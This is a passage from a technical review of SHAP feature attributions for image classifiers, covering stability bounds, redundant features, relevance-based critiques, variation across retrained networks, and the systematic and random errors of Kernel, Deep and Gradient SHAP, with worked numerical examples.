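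Lin and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds are loose. In the blank-image example, dimming the picture from 1 to 0.9 changes the map from (−0.5, 0, 0.5) to (−0.45, 0, 0.45), a distance of about 0.07. The bound is 0.85, 12 times as large. The bounds are still useful for guiding training. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights that tends to lower $L$, made Shapley attributions more stable under random noise on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ten classes of ImageNet. However, strong weight decay reduced accuracy on the ImageNet classes.

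A map can be stable in this way and still not make sense. The map of the blank image changes smoothly as the image dims, but at every brightness above zero it shows edges that are not in the image.

### Should a duplicate change the explanation?

*Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues, 2026) proposes four requirements for reliable explanations and claims that SHAP fails the one about redundant features. Its motivating example is a model that receives the temperature in both Celsius and Fahrenheit. The second reading adds no information, so it should not change which factor the explanation presents as important.

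They model a near-duplicate of feature $x_i$ as

$$x_j = \alpha x_i + \sqrt{1-\alpha^2}\,Z$$

where $Z$ is independent noise, so that $x_j$ becomes an exact copy as $\alpha$ approaches 1. The test compares two explanations. For one, they explain the full input and delete the attribution of $x_j$. For the other, they delete $x_j$ from the input, add its redundant part to $x_i$, which becomes $x_i + \alpha x_i$, and explain the smaller input. The difference between the two explanations has to vanish as $\alpha$ approaches 1.

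The test's motivation is reasonable, but the test is unfair because it combines two inputs and discards one of their attributions. Suppose a model adds two copies of a feature, each with a value of 1, and the baseline is zero. Each copy gets a Shapley value of 1. Merging them creates a single feature with a value of 2, which produces the whole output and so gets a Shapley value of 2. The test compares this with the 1 that remains after deleting one attribution from the original explanation, so SHAP fails.

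Any method that satisfies efficiency has this problem. If merging the copies leaves the full and empty outputs unchanged, the attributions must have the same total before and after. The remaining attributions can then stay the same only if the deleted copy's attribution was zero. If the model treats the copies alike, symmetry makes the other copy's attribution zero too, even when the output depends only on the copies. However, a method that gives every feature an attribution of zero gets a perfect score.

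A fairer test would add the two shares and compare the sum with the share of the merged feature. SHAP passes this test in the example above, but not always. In the earlier example from Kumar and colleagues, which used conditional removal, adding a copy of feature B raised the combined share from 5 to 16/3. The extra 1/3 came from feature A, although the copy added no information.

So the claim that SHAP mishandles redundancy still holds in a weaker form, and the removal rule matters again. With a fixed baseline, a copy that the network ignores gets zero and B keeps its 5. The problem matters in practice for images because doubling the resolution turns each pixel into four copies. When each copy is a separate player, Shapley values do not guarantee that the four shares add up to the original pixel's share, though that would be a fair requirement.

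### Features that decide the output and score zero

The earlier result, that a feature can matter and still score exactly zero, depends on what "matters" means. Joao Marques-Silva, a computer scientist who works on logic-based explanations, and his co-authors use such cases to argue that even exact SHAP scores mislead people. They call a set of features sufficient if fixing them at their current values guarantees the prediction, whatever values the other features take. A sufficient set is minimal if no smaller set inside it is also sufficient. A feature matters, or is "relevant", if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set, and is irrelevant otherwise. For numerical outputs, the user can choose how much the output can change and still count as the same prediction.

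Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, illustrate the objection with a model of two features, each either 0 or 1:

| | $x_2 = 0$ | $x_2 = 1$ |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1 = 0$ | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| $x_1 = 1$ | 1 | 1 |

The input to explain is (1, 1), with an output of 1. Fixing $x_1$ at 1 guarantees that output, so $x_1$ is relevant and $x_2$ is not. The value function averages the output over all possible values of the missing features. It gives 0.75 with nothing known, 1 with $x_1$ known, 1.25 with $x_2$ known and 1 with both. Feature $x_1$ therefore adds 0.25 if it comes first and −0.25 if it comes second. These average to a SHAP score of 0, even though $x_1$ alone determines the prediction. Feature $x_2$ adds 0.5 if it comes first and 0 if it comes second, so its score is 0.25 despite being irrelevant.

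In a second example with three features, the only relevant feature scores 0, while the two irrelevant features score 0.083 and −0.5. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that for any number of yes-or-no features from four up, there are functions and inputs for which an irrelevant feature has the largest absolute score.

It would be natural to blame the abrupt jumps in these small tables, but *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) argues that smoother models have the same problem. The two-feature model makes this easy to check. Let both features take any value from 0 to 1 with equal probability, and let the output be

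$$f(x_1,x_2) = x_1 + (1-x_1)(2x_2 - 0.5)$$

This function matches the table at its corners and has a Lipschitz constant of at most 2.5, so it has no jumps. The four averages and the SHAP scores of 0 and 0.25 are the same as before. The guarantee from Lin and colleagues applies to this model, but it ensures only that the misleading scores change slowly.

In SHAP's defense, it explains the gap between the output and its average, here 1 − 0.75, and learning $x_2$ first does raise the expected output. But a user who reads a score of zero as "this feature made no difference" would be badly wrong about $x_1$.

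In *Towards trustable SHAP scores*, Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024) trace the problem to the value function rather than the Shapley value itself, and propose several replacements. The same group's *The Explanation Game – Rekindled* (2025, not the 2019 paper with a similar title) uses one based on sufficiency. This replacement keeps the Shapley formula but changes $v(S)$, which in the simplest form is 1 if the features in $S$ are sufficient for the prediction and 0 otherwise.

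With this value function, irrelevant features always score zero. If adding feature $i$ makes an insufficient set sufficient, every minimal sufficient set inside the enlarged set contains $i$, so $i$ is relevant. A relevant feature always gets a positive score, because adding it completes at least one minimal sufficient set and never makes a sufficient set insufficient. In the two-feature example, the scores become 1 for $x_1$ and 0 for $x_2$.

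The new rule also changes the map of the blank image. If no pixel can be brighter than white, which is 1, keeping pixels 1 and 2 white guarantees an output of 0, and no other pair does. Pixels 1, 2 and 3 therefore score 1/2, 1/2 and 0. With a black baseline, pixel 2 scored zero and pixel 3 scored highest.

This change does not help with the detector that has two copies of a pattern. For that detector, a set of pixels is sufficient exactly when it contains a complete copy. This is the same game as before, so each pixel still gets 1/4. A better value function can remove misleading effects of masking, but not the even split between interchangeable copies, which comes from the Shapley value.

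The scores also lose information that an ordinary SHAP map contains. They always add up to 1, however high the network's output is. They are never negative, so they cannot show evidence against the predicted class.

The condition "whatever values the others take" is very strict for photographs, because it covers static, collages and patterns that an attacker has designed to fool the network. Small changes to many different sets of pixels can often alter a prediction, so nearly every pixel would probably count as relevant. Checking sufficiency means showing that no possible filling changes the prediction, which is much harder than averaging over a sample. Létoffé and colleagues identify some families of classifiers for which exact computation is feasible, and describe a modification to the SHAP software that fixes some of the known problems with almost no extra computation. Limiting the condition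 to realistic fillings would make it more sensible for photographs, but would again require knowing which pixel values are plausible alongside the ones that stay.

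## Retraining the same network and comparing its explanations

Training the same design again on the same data produces a different network, whereas shifting an image or changing the baseline leaves the network unchanged. The networks differ because training starts from random weights, uses the images in a random order, and often includes dropout, which switches off random units at each step to reduce overfitting. The new network is usually about as accurate as the old one. Statisticians call the existence of many equally good models for one dataset the Rashomon effect.

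Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, trained pools of 100 small convolutional networks and varied these sources of chance separately and together. On CIFAR-10, accuracy within a pool had a standard deviation of only 0.3 to 0.5 percentage points. They then used four attribution methods, not including SHAP, to compare attribution maps for pairs of networks that predicted the same class. For images, the choice of which source to vary made little difference.

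### A classifier that tells two networks apart

Watson, Awwad Shiekh Hasan and Al Moubayed (2021), in *Agree to Disagree*, tested SHAP. They trained several network designs on MNIST digits and fine-tuned DenseNet-121, a deep convolutional network, to detect edema (excess fluid) in chest X-rays from the MIMIC-CXR collection. They trained each design repeatedly, changing only the random seed, the order of the training images or the dropout rate.

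To compare two networks, $a$ and $b$, they computed a SHAP map of each test image for both. They then trained a logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, to guess from a map which network it came from. If its accuracy is $M_{ab}$, the separability of the two networks is

$$S_{ab} = 2\,|M_{ab} - 0.5|$$

and the consistency of a design is 1 minus the average separability over all pairs. Guessing at random gives an accuracy of 0.5, a separability of 0 and a consistency of 1.

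For two convolutional networks trained on MNIST with different seeds, the accuracy was 0.973. The separability is therefore 2 × 0.473 = 0.946, and the consistency of this pair is 0.054. The averages for whole designs were:

| Model | Data | Consistency of SHAP maps | Accuracy on the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | MNIST | 0.94 | 94% |
| Network with two convolution layers | MNIST | 0.07 | 99% |
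| ResNet-18 | MNIST | 0 | 99% |
| Ensemble of 10 ResNets | MNIST | 0.22 | 99% |
| DenseNet-121 | X-rays | 0.33 | 76% |
| Ensemble of 3 DenseNets | X-rays | 0.34 | 81% |

In their abstract, Watson and colleagues contrast a consistency of about 33% for deep networks with 94% for support vector machines, an older kind of classifier. The 33% is the DenseNet average over six comparisons and corresponds to telling the networks apart with an average accuracy of about 0.83. But the 94% comes from MNIST, so the comparison mixes two datasets. The gap is wider on MNIST alone, where the convolutional networks score between 0 and 7%.

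The high score of the support vector machines is not surprising, because training one is a convex problem with essentially a single solution. Retraining with a new seed or a new order should therefore produce nearly the same classifier. The result is a useful check that the score stays high when the classifier barely changes. It doesn't show that support vector machines use better evidence, since a classifier can rely on the same irrelevant cue every time.

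### What the score measures

Watson and colleagues describe $M_{ab}$ as the average training accuracy from tenfold cross-validation, which trains a classifier on nine tenths of the data and normally reports its accuracy on the remaining tenth. If they instead used the accuracy on the nine tenths, the score could be high merely because the maps have many pixels. A linear classifier with $d$ inputs can perfectly separate any two groups totaling at most $d+1$ points, unless the points line up in some special way.

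This is a minor problem for MNIST. The test set of 10,000 images gives 20,000 maps for each pair of networks, and each map has 784 pixels. A linear classifier trained on these maps with random labels would get roughly 58% of them right, far below 97%. The MNIST networks therefore produce systematically different maps.

For the X-rays, the main text of the paper gives neither the resolution of the maps nor the number of test images. At 224 × 224, the usual input size for DenseNet-121, a map has 50,176 pixels. With fewer than about 25,000 test images (the whole edema dataset has 77,483), an unrestricted linear classifier could perfectly separate any two networks on the maps it was trained on. The consistency would then be 0 whatever the networks had learned. It was 0.33, so Watson and colleagues probably used held-out accuracy, smaller maps or a restricted classifier.

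Held-out accuracy would have the opposite bias, because with few images and many pixels, the logistic regression may miss a real difference and make the networks look more consistent than they are. The DenseNets' higher score is therefore weak evidence that X-ray explanations are more stable than digit explanations.

Even with plenty of images, the score is sensitive to differences that no viewer would notice. Suppose the attributions at 784 pixels vary independently from image to image, and the two networks' average attributions differ by 0.14 standard deviations at every pixel. A classifier using one pixel would identify the network correctly only 53% of the time. A linear classifier using all of them would be right about 97% of the time, which is close to the real classifier's accuracy.

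Watson and colleagues also found possible evidence of systematic differences of this sort. They used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, to compare the SHAP values of the MNIST networks, and got 0.89 to 0.99. If they applied it to individual attributions, nearly all of one network's values were below some threshold and nearly all of the other's were above it. That would suggest an overall offset between the two sets of maps at least as much as a disagreement about which pixels matter.

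The consistency score can also be a perfect 1 when two networks' explanations disagree completely, because the logistic regression never compares the two maps of the same image. Suppose network A gives two pixels the attributions (1, −1) on half of the images and (−1, 1) on the other half, while network B does the reverse on every image. The two collections of maps are identical, so no classifier can tell them apart.

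### Signal and noise in thirty networks

Woerl, Disselhoff and Wand (2023), in *Initialization Noise in Image Gradients and Saliency Maps*, do compare maps of the same image. They trained 30 randomly initialised networks of each design and computed the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the attributions at every pixel. Their signal-to-noise ratio divides the length of one by the length of the other:

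$$r = \frac{\|\mu\|}{\|\sigma\|}$$

For example, suppose a photograph of a dog shows both ears and a tail, and half of the networks recognise dogs by the ears and half by the tail. If the attributions to ears and tail are (1, 0) for the first half and (0, 1) for the second, the mean and standard deviation are both (0.5, 0.5), and $r$ is 1.

The results for CIFAR-10 and Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, cover three convolutional designs: VGG19, ResNet-18 and ResNet-101.

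| Method | Lowest ratio | Highest ratio |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.25 | 0.42 |
| Plain gradients | 0.44 | 0.59 |
| LIME | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Grad-CAM, top layer | 0.82 | 3.17 |

SHAP had the lowest ratio of all eight methods for every combination of network and dataset. Woerl and colleagues suggest that this need not be a defect, because a method highly specific to the features a network uses may show the effects of initialisation more clearly than a blurry one. Random error in computing SHAP for a fixed network may also add to the noise.

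A signal-to-noise ratio is hard to picture, but it converts roughly into the cosine similarity from the shift test. If $r$ is the true ratio, two independently trained networks have maps with a similarity of about

$$\frac{r^2}{1+r^2}$$

In the ears-and-tail example this is 0.5, which is right, because half of all pairs agree completely and half have nothing in common. The measured ratios need a small correction because the mean of 30 maps still contains some noise. Even maps of pure noise would have a ratio of about $1/\sqrt{30}$, or 0.18. Subtracting 1/30 from $r^2$ gives similarities of only about 0.03 to 0.12 for SHAP.

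Woerl and colleagues also trained networks from the same initial weights, so that only the random choices made during training varied. The ratio for gradients rose from 0.69 to 0.83, so initialisation accounts for only part of the noise. In small networks trained on Fashion-MNIST, more filters per layer raised the ratio, while more layers, ReLU units or max pooling lowered it.

They hand-picked their most striking pictures to show large variations. *RoSHAP* (2026) instead shows three runs chosen at random from 50 bootstrap runs of a vision transformer, and the patches that contribute to a correct prediction still vary noticeably. Results can be steadier at a coarser level. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) reports that correlations between the region scores of different models stayed stable across seeds for two convolutional designs, although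 the attribution maps can vary.

### Averaging over networks

Woerl and colleagues propose reducing the noise by training tens of networks and averaging their maps. Independent noise shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ networks, so averaging 30 raises the signal-to-noise ratio about 5.5-fold and averaging 50 raises it about sevenfold. The researchers say this lifts every method's ratio well above 1.

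Watson and colleagues seem to have found otherwise. Their ensemble of three DenseNets had a consistency of 0.34, against 0.33 for single networks. Their ensemble of ten ResNets raised consistency from 0 to 0.22, but this was still far below that of the support vector machines.

Part of the explanation is the number of networks. The corrected ratios for SHAP give a rough idea of how similar two averages would be if each came from its own set of $n$ networks:

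| Networks in each average | Cosine similarity of the two averages |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 to 0.12 |
| 3 | 0.08 to 0.30 |
| 10 | 0.2 to 0.6 |
| 30 | 0.5 to 0.8 |
| 50 | 0.6 to 0.9 |

Three networks are too few for stable maps, and even 30 may not be enough for SHAP, because in the worst case the corrected ratio for 30 networks is still slightly below 1.

A remedy can remove most of the noise and still score badly on Watson and colleagues' measure. In the example with 784 pixels, averaging ten networks would shrink the difference at each pixel from 0.14 to 0.04 standard deviations, but the logistic regression would still identify the right ensemble 73% of the time, for a consistency of 0.54.

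One group explains an ensemble, and the other averages the maps of its members. For exact Shapley values, these give the same result if the ensemble averages its members' raw scores, because Shapley values are linear. But the DenseNet ensemble takes a vote, so the two are no longer equal, and its members learned from different subsets of the data. The method behind the ResNet ensemble deliberately makes the members diverse. So neither ensemble is quite the average that Woerl and colleagues mean.

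In a follow-up, *Using model explanations to guide deep learning models towards consistent explanations* (2022), Watson, Awwad Shiekh Hasan and Al Moubayed trained ensembles of ten networks to give consistent explanations. They trained a small additional network to identify which member of the ensemble had produced a SHAP map, and trained the members to prevent that identification while also learning the task. Consistency rose on all six tasks, from 0.02 to 0.10 for predicting deaths from hospital records and from 0.59 to 0.94 for classifying diabetes risk.

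The training lowered the diabetes classifier's accuracy from 83% to 72%. It also targets much the same thing that the consistency score measures, and a separate measure of agreement on the diabetes task rose only from 0.52 to 0.54. All six tasks use tabular data. Watson and colleagues left images for later because it is hard to say which pixels in two pictures correspond.

### Different architectures, similar accuracy

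Networks can also differ in architecture. Kanamugire and Djoumessi (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, trained four architectures to find malaria parasites in images of single blood cells. The three convolutional networks, ResNet-18, MobileNetV3 and EfficientNet-B0, reached accuracies of 96.1%, 96.3% and 96.2%, and a vision transformer reached 95.8%. A Friedman test comparing their rankings across five cross-validation folds found no significant difference (p = 0.47), although a test on five folds can detect only fairly large differences.

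The SHAP maps looked less alike. For EfficientNet and MobileNet, the largest attributions clustered around the parasite, while for ResNet-18 they were scattered across the whole image. The scatter could come from the architecture or from that particular training run, and a map from a second ResNet-18 trained with a new seed would help distinguish the two. Cross-validation had already produced five trained copies of each architecture that could be used for this check.

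Kanamugire and Djoumessi also compared SHAP with Integrated Gradients. They marked a pixel as an agreement if its value was more than one standard deviation above the average in both methods' maps. Both agreements and disagreements were scattered in specks with no clear shape. They give no overall figure for agreement.

The SHAP software in this study averages Integrated Gradients over baselines drawn from a reference set, so the two methods should be closely related. For any one network, their disagreement must come from the choice of baseline or from approximation error.

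To test whether the maps highlight anything the networks use, Kanamugire and Djoumessi divided each image into 196 patches and hid or revealed them in order of attribution. On 100 images, every method beat a random order for all three convolutional networks. So a SHAP map can look noisy at the pixel level and still rank patches usefully.

Noise in the image was more damaging. They added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to images that the networks had classified correctly, and accuracy fell to 73% for ResNet-18, 70% for MobileNet and 51% for EfficientNet. They report that no explanation method was robust, and that maps often changed while predictions were still accurate. In the text they give numbers for Grad-CAM, whose maps kept a rank correlation above 0.9 with the originals under mild corruption but not under heavier corruption. They show the deterioration of SHAP maps only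 in pictures.

### Unstable explanations or different networks

When two equally accurate networks get different SHAP maps, the explanations may be unreliable, or the networks may use different evidence. Watson and colleagues favour the second reading. They checked the maps with standard measures of explanation quality and found that these correlated only weakly with consistency (0.4 and −0.3). They also compared the layers of MNIST networks trained with different seeds. The final layers were similar but the middle layers were not, and the researchers think this explains why the networks' predictions match even though their SHAP maps differ.

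The comparison of layers is weak support for this because exact Shapley values depend only on the network's outputs for whole and partly masked images. Two networks that produce the same outputs have identical SHAP maps, even if their layers are completely different.

The linearity argument from the shift test gives better support. If two networks' exact maps differ for the same image and baseline, the networks must respond differently to at least one masked image. A change in the exact map after retraining therefore reflects a real change in the value function, and any further instability comes from the estimator.

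Networks can easily differ in this way when several features carry the same information. In the dog example, a network that relies on ears and a network that relies on a tail classify every complete photograph alike. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) argues that with strongly correlated features, no ranking can be faithful to each model, stable across models and complete. A faithful ranking puts ears first for one network and the tail first for the other, so a ranking that stays the same for both must either be wrong about one of them or leave the two features unranked.

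In one experiment, the order of 23% of feature pairs was unstable across 50 models trained on the same data. The figure rose to 37% when the test set also changed with each model. Studies that change the model and the test set together therefore exaggerate the effect of retraining.

But a difference on masked images isn't yet a difference in the evidence used on real ones. Two networks may both recognise a dog by its ears and react differently to grey holes. Apicella and colleagues likewise warn that different attribution maps are not conclusive evidence of different mechanisms. Three checks, in this order, would separate the possibilities:

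1. Compute the map of one network twice with fresh random samples. If the two maps differ as much as the maps of two networks do, the estimator can account for the disagreement. *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* (2025) avoids this problem in part of its study by using logistic regression, for which SHAP always returns the same explanation of a given model.
2. Run both networks on the same masked images. If their outputs agree on all of them, their exact maps must agree too.
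3. Change the disputed region in a realistic way, for example by replacing the dog's ears with plausible background. If this lowers one network's score and not the other's, the two networks use different evidence.

None of the studies of retrained image networks described here includes the third check. Their results make it likely that retrained networks respond differently to masked images, but it is still unclear how much the networks differ in the evidence they use on intact photographs.

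### Explaining the network or the data

Whether the variation is a fault depends on what the map is for. Woerl and colleagues have in mind a researcher who trains a classifier on tissue samples to learn which visible features predict how a tumour will respond to treatment. The network is only a tool for this researcher, and a feature that appears in one map and vanishes after retraining is a poor basis for a biological claim. Averaging the maps therefore makes sense. In the dog example, it gives the ears and tail 0.5 each, which is a fair summary of the evidence in the photographs.

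But the averaged map describes neither network. Someone approving one particular X-ray classifier needs to know what that classifier does. Watson and colleagues cite a pneumonia classifier that relied on a metal token in the image because it revealed which hospital had taken the X-ray. If one network in 30 learned to use such a token, averaging would cut the token's attribution to a thirtieth and probably hide it from the person approving that network. If all 30 learned to use it, averaging would make the token stand out more, and the researcher could mistake it for a sign of disease.

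## Comparing SHAP estimates with known answers

Computing a network's SHAP map twice, with fresh random samples, reveals random error but not errors that are the same every time. Detecting those requires comparing the estimate with the right answer, which is available only for small examples and specially built tests.

### How much sampling a photograph needs

Many ImageNet networks take images of 224 × 224 pixels. If every pixel is a player, there are 50,176 players and about $10^{15,104}$ coalitions, so nobody can run the network on all of them. Instead, we can sample random orders of the pixels. For each order, we start from the baseline, add the pixels one at a time, and run the network after each addition. This gives one marginal contribution for every pixel and takes 50,177 evaluations, including the one for the empty coalition, or about 50 seconds at 1,000 images per second.

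Let $X_k$ be the contribution of pixel $i$ in the $k$-th of $m$ random orders. Each $X_k$ has the Shapley value $\phi_i$ as its mean and some variance $\sigma_i^2$. The orders are independent, so their variances add:

$$\text{Var}\left(\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}X_k\right) = \frac{1}{m^2}\cdot m\,\sigma_i^2 = \frac{\sigma_i^2}{m}$$

The typical error is the square root of this, $\sigma_i/\sqrt{m}$. Halving the error therefore takes four times as many orders.

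$\sigma_i$ depends on interactions between pixels. If the network is a sum over pixels and the baseline is fixed, a pixel contributes the same amount in every order, so $\sigma_i$ is 0 and a single order gives the exact map. In the detector with two copies of a pattern, each of the four bright pixels contributes 1 in a quarter of the orders and 0 in the rest, so $\sigma_i$ is 0.43. After 100 orders, the typical error is 0.04 on a true value of 0.25.

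Shapley values can be much harder to estimate for large images. Suppose that in each order, the output jumps from 0 to 1 when one particular pixel joins, and that this pixel is equally likely to be any of the 50,176. Each pixel's Shapley value is then 1/50,176. Reducing the typical error to a tenth of that value takes about 5 million orders, or eight years at 1,000 images per second. With 1,000 orders, which take 14 hours, two maps of the same image and network would have a cosine similarity of 0.02. That is lower than the 0.03 to 0.12 estimated earlier for SHAP maps of retrained networks. Real networks probably respond more gradually, but a noisy estimator could produce similarities that low without any retraining.

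Checking that the contributions add up to $v(N) - v(\emptyset)$ doesn't help detect the noise. The contributions from any single order have this sum, because each intermediate output is added once and subtracted once. A map from one random order therefore satisfies efficiency exactly, however far it is from the Shapley values.

### A rectifier with two inputs

Most software avoids the long walk through every pixel by using one of three shortcuts: Kernel SHAP, Deep SHAP or Gradient SHAP. A single ReLU unit, or rectifier, is enough to show that they do not all compute the same thing. Let

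$$f(x_1,x_2) = \max(0,\; x_1+x_2-1)$$

with input (2, 1) and baseline (0, 0). The output is 0 with neither feature present, 1 with only $x_1$, 0 with only $x_2$, and 2 with both.

| Order | $x_1$ adds | $x_2$ adds |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1$, then $x_2$ | 1 | 1 |
| $x_2$, then $x_1$ | 2 | 0 |
| Average | 1.5 | 0.5 |

The exact Shapley values are therefore 1.5 and 0.5.

### Kernel SHAP

Kernel SHAP treats the problem as a regression. It has four steps:

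1. Choose some coalitions at random.
2. For each one, fill in the missing pixels from the baseline and run the network.
3. Give each coalition a weight that depends on its size.
4. Find the additive explanation that best fits the outputs, by weighted least squares.

For a coalition of $s$ out of $n$ players, Lundberg and Lee derive the weight

$$\frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{s}\,s\,(n-s)}$$

When every coalition is included, this weighted fit gives the exact Shapley values. The empty and full coalitions have infinite weight, and the highest finite weights go to coalitions that are nearly empty or nearly full. For a 784-pixel digit, images with exactly one pixel present or missing have 14% of the total finite weight.

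In the rectifier example, the attributions have to add up to 2. The two remaining coalitions have equal weights, so the regression minimises

$$(\phi_1-1)^2+(\phi_2-0)^2 \quad\text{with}\quad \phi_1+\phi_2=2$$

The solution is 1.5 and 0.5, which is correct. If the sample happened to contain only the coalition with $x_1$, the result would be 1 and 1. If it contained only the coalition with $x_2$, the result would be 2 and 0. These differences are random error, which shrinks as the sample grows.

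Lundberg and Lee report that the regression needs fewer evaluations than earlier sampling methods to reach similar accuracy. The regression uses every output to estimate all the attributions together, whereas the earlier methods estimated each one separately.

The regression is also difficult to run on large images. For 50,176 pixels, it uses a table of 2.5 billion numbers, which takes up 20 gigabytes at the usual 64-bit precision. It also needs at least 50,175 different coalitions, because with fewer, many attribution maps fit the outputs equally well. Software can pick one of these maps by penalising nonzero attributions, but this adds a systematic error by pushing small attributions to zero. Grouping pixels into regions greatly reduces the computation.

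### Deep SHAP

Deep SHAP builds on the older method DeepLIFT. It works out shares for small components of the network, such as one ReLU unit, and passes them backwards from the output to the pixels.

The simplest way to pass shares through a unit is the rescale rule. Suppose the unit computes $g(h)$, where $h$ is a weighted sum of its inputs, and that $h$ would be $h'$ for the baseline $b$. Each input then gets

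$$\phi_i = \frac{g(h)-g(h')}{h-h'}\; w_i\,(x_i-b_i)$$

In a convolutional layer, $h$ is one cell of a feature map before the ReLU. The fractions multiply from layer to layer, much as gradients do, and a pixel's attribution is the sum over all its paths to the output. For each baseline, the computation takes about as long as one ordinary backward pass.

In the rectifier example, $h$ rises from −1 to 2 and the output rises from 0 to 2, so the fraction is 2/3. The attributions are 2/3 × 2 = 4/3 and 2/3 × 1 = 2/3. They add up to the correct total of 2, but they are not the Shapley values. The rule divides the total in proportion to how much each input changed $h$, without accounting for the fact that only $x_1$ can activate the unit alone.

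The same problem arises with pooling. In the image 1 1 1 0 0, the earlier detector for two neighbouring bright pixels finds the pattern twice, and the two copies share pixel 2. The exact Shapley values for the three bright pixels are 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. Lundberg and Lee's fast method for computing exact Shapley values for a maximum gives each of the two active cells in the feature map a share of 1/2. The rescale rule then divides each share evenly between the cell's two pixels, which gives 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. This result is wrong even though each component's shares are correct, because Deep SHAP treats the two cells as if one could be removed without affecting the other, when removing pixel 2 switches off both.

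DeepLIFT's more elaborate rule, RevealCancel, separates the inputs that push a unit up from those that push it down. It computes exact Shapley values for the two groups, then divides each group's value among its inputs in proportion to their contributions. This doesn't help in the rectifier example, because both inputs push the unit up and are therefore in the same group. Separating the inputs at their average contribution instead would put $x_1$ and $x_2$ in different groups and give the exact values.

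In *Explaining Models by Propagating Shapley Values*, Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2019) tested a modified RevealCancel rule, apparently of this kind, on a ReLU unit with four inputs, $\max(0, x_1+x_2+x_3+x_4+100)$, for which exact Shapley values are easy to compute. Over 100 random inputs, with a baseline of zero, the modified rule was much closer to the exact values than the rescale rule and somewhat closer than the original RevealCancel. They still used the rescale rule for many of their other evaluations.

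### What changed in Deep SHAP's baselines

In the 2019 paper, Chen and colleagues also corrected a mistake in the original Deep SHAP, which compared the image with a single baseline, the average of the training images. They show that the correct method is to compute a separate map for each baseline and then average the maps.

The proof swaps the order of two averages. An interventional SHAP value averages marginal contributions over orderings of the players, and each contribution is itself an average over baselines. Averaging over the baselines last gives the same number, so the interventional SHAP value is the average of the SHAP values for each single baseline.

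A one-pixel example shows why an average image can't replace the individual baselines. Let $f(x)=\max(0,x-1)$, let the pixel's value be 2, and let the baseline be 0 or 2 with equal chance. The pixel's attribution is 1 for the first baseline and 0 for the second, so the correct answer is 0.5. But the average baseline is 1, where the output is 0, so the original method would give 1.

Chen and colleagues illustrate the benefit of several baselines on a convolutional network that classified CIFAR-10 photographs with 76% accuracy. When the baseline was a black image, dark regions received low attributions, as in the earlier example of the black cat. With 1,000 random baselines, some dark regions that plausibly mattered received higher attributions. The pictures don't show how close either set of attributions is to exact Shapley values. Chen and colleagues also compare the new procedure with the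 black baseline, not with the average image that the original Deep SHAP used.

For a fixed set of baselines, Deep SHAP has no random error, so running it twice would give the same map and a perfect reliability score. That score would be misleading because both maps contain the same error from the rescale rule. Using more baselines corrects the average over baselines but does not remove this error.

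A small systematic error can be preferable to a large random one. Chen and colleagues also explained a model that fed the output of a recurrent network into decision trees. They ranked the features by attribution, revealed them to the model in that order, and measured how quickly its predictions recovered. Deep SHAP did slightly better than Kernel SHAP with 2,000 samples and another sampling method with 4,000. They suspect that noise worsened the sampling methods' results. The test measures how useful the ranking is, so it doesn't establish which method is closer to the Shapley values.

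### Gradient SHAP

As described earlier, Gradient SHAP samples random points between random baselines and the image. It multiplies the network's gradient at each point by $x-b$, where $b$ is the baseline, and averages the results. With one baseline and enough draws, it approaches the Integrated Gradients value

$$\phi_i = (x_i-b_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(b+t(x-b)\big)\,dt$$

This is a path integral, which starts at the baseline and raises all the pixels together, a little at a time, whereas the Shapley value switches on whole pixels one after another. Chen and colleagues point out that the path integral corresponds to the Aumann–Shapley value, a different game-theory concept.

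In the rectifier example, the path is $(2t, t)$. The unit is inactive until $t=1/3$ and has a gradient of 1 for both inputs after that. The average gradient is therefore 2/3, and the attributions are 4/3 and 2/3, the same as under Deep SHAP's rescale rule. The two methods can disagree in networks with more than one layer, but they always agree for a single layer of ReLU units whose outputs are added with fixed weights, because each unit's input changes at a constant rate along the path.

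Gradient SHAP also has random error. With Captum's default of five draws, the most likely attributions to $x_1$ and $x_2$ in this example are 1.2 and 0.6, or 1.6 and 0.8. There is a 13% chance that all five points lie beyond $t=1/3$, which gives 2 and 1, a total of 3 when the output is only 2. More draws bring the total closer to 2, but $x_1$ always gets twice as much as $x_2$, when it should get three times as much.

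The gap can be wider than this. For $f=x_1^2x_2$, with input (1, 1) and a baseline of zeros, the output is 0 if either feature is missing, so the Shapley values are 1/2 each. The path integral gives 2/3 for $x_1$ and 1/3 for $x_2$.

| Method | Result for the rectifier | Random error | Systematic error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel SHAP | 1.5 and 0.5 | Sampled coalitions and baselines | Any penalty on nonzero attributions |
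| Deep SHAP, rescale rule | 1.33 and 0.67 | Sampled baselines | Proportional split within each unit |
| Gradient SHAP | 1.33 and 0.67 | Sampled points and baselines | All pixels change together |

The table gives the results after enough sampling to remove random error. Two papers can therefore report different quantities as "SHAP values" for the same network and baseline. For example, Gradient SHAP failed in the earlier test where Crabbé and van der Schaar shifted images, but that result doesn't carry over to Kernel SHAP.

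### Circles and squares

To test attribution methods on a larger network, researchers have to build a task whose answer they know. Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2022), in *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods*, did this for geoscience, where researchers use convolutional networks to detect patterns such as clouds and weather fronts. They generated 65 × 65 pixel images of circular and square frames, with random numbers, sizes and positions. The network's task was to classify each image by which kind of frame covered more pixels.

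The network had three convolution layers, each followed by max pooling, and then three dense layers. Mamalakis and colleagues trained it on 450,000 images so that it would learn the task almost perfectly, and it classified just over 99% of the test images correctly. If the answer is "squares", every pixel in a square frame should count in favour, every pixel in a circular frame should count against, and the background should get zero. The researchers treated this as the true map, with a blank image as the baseline.

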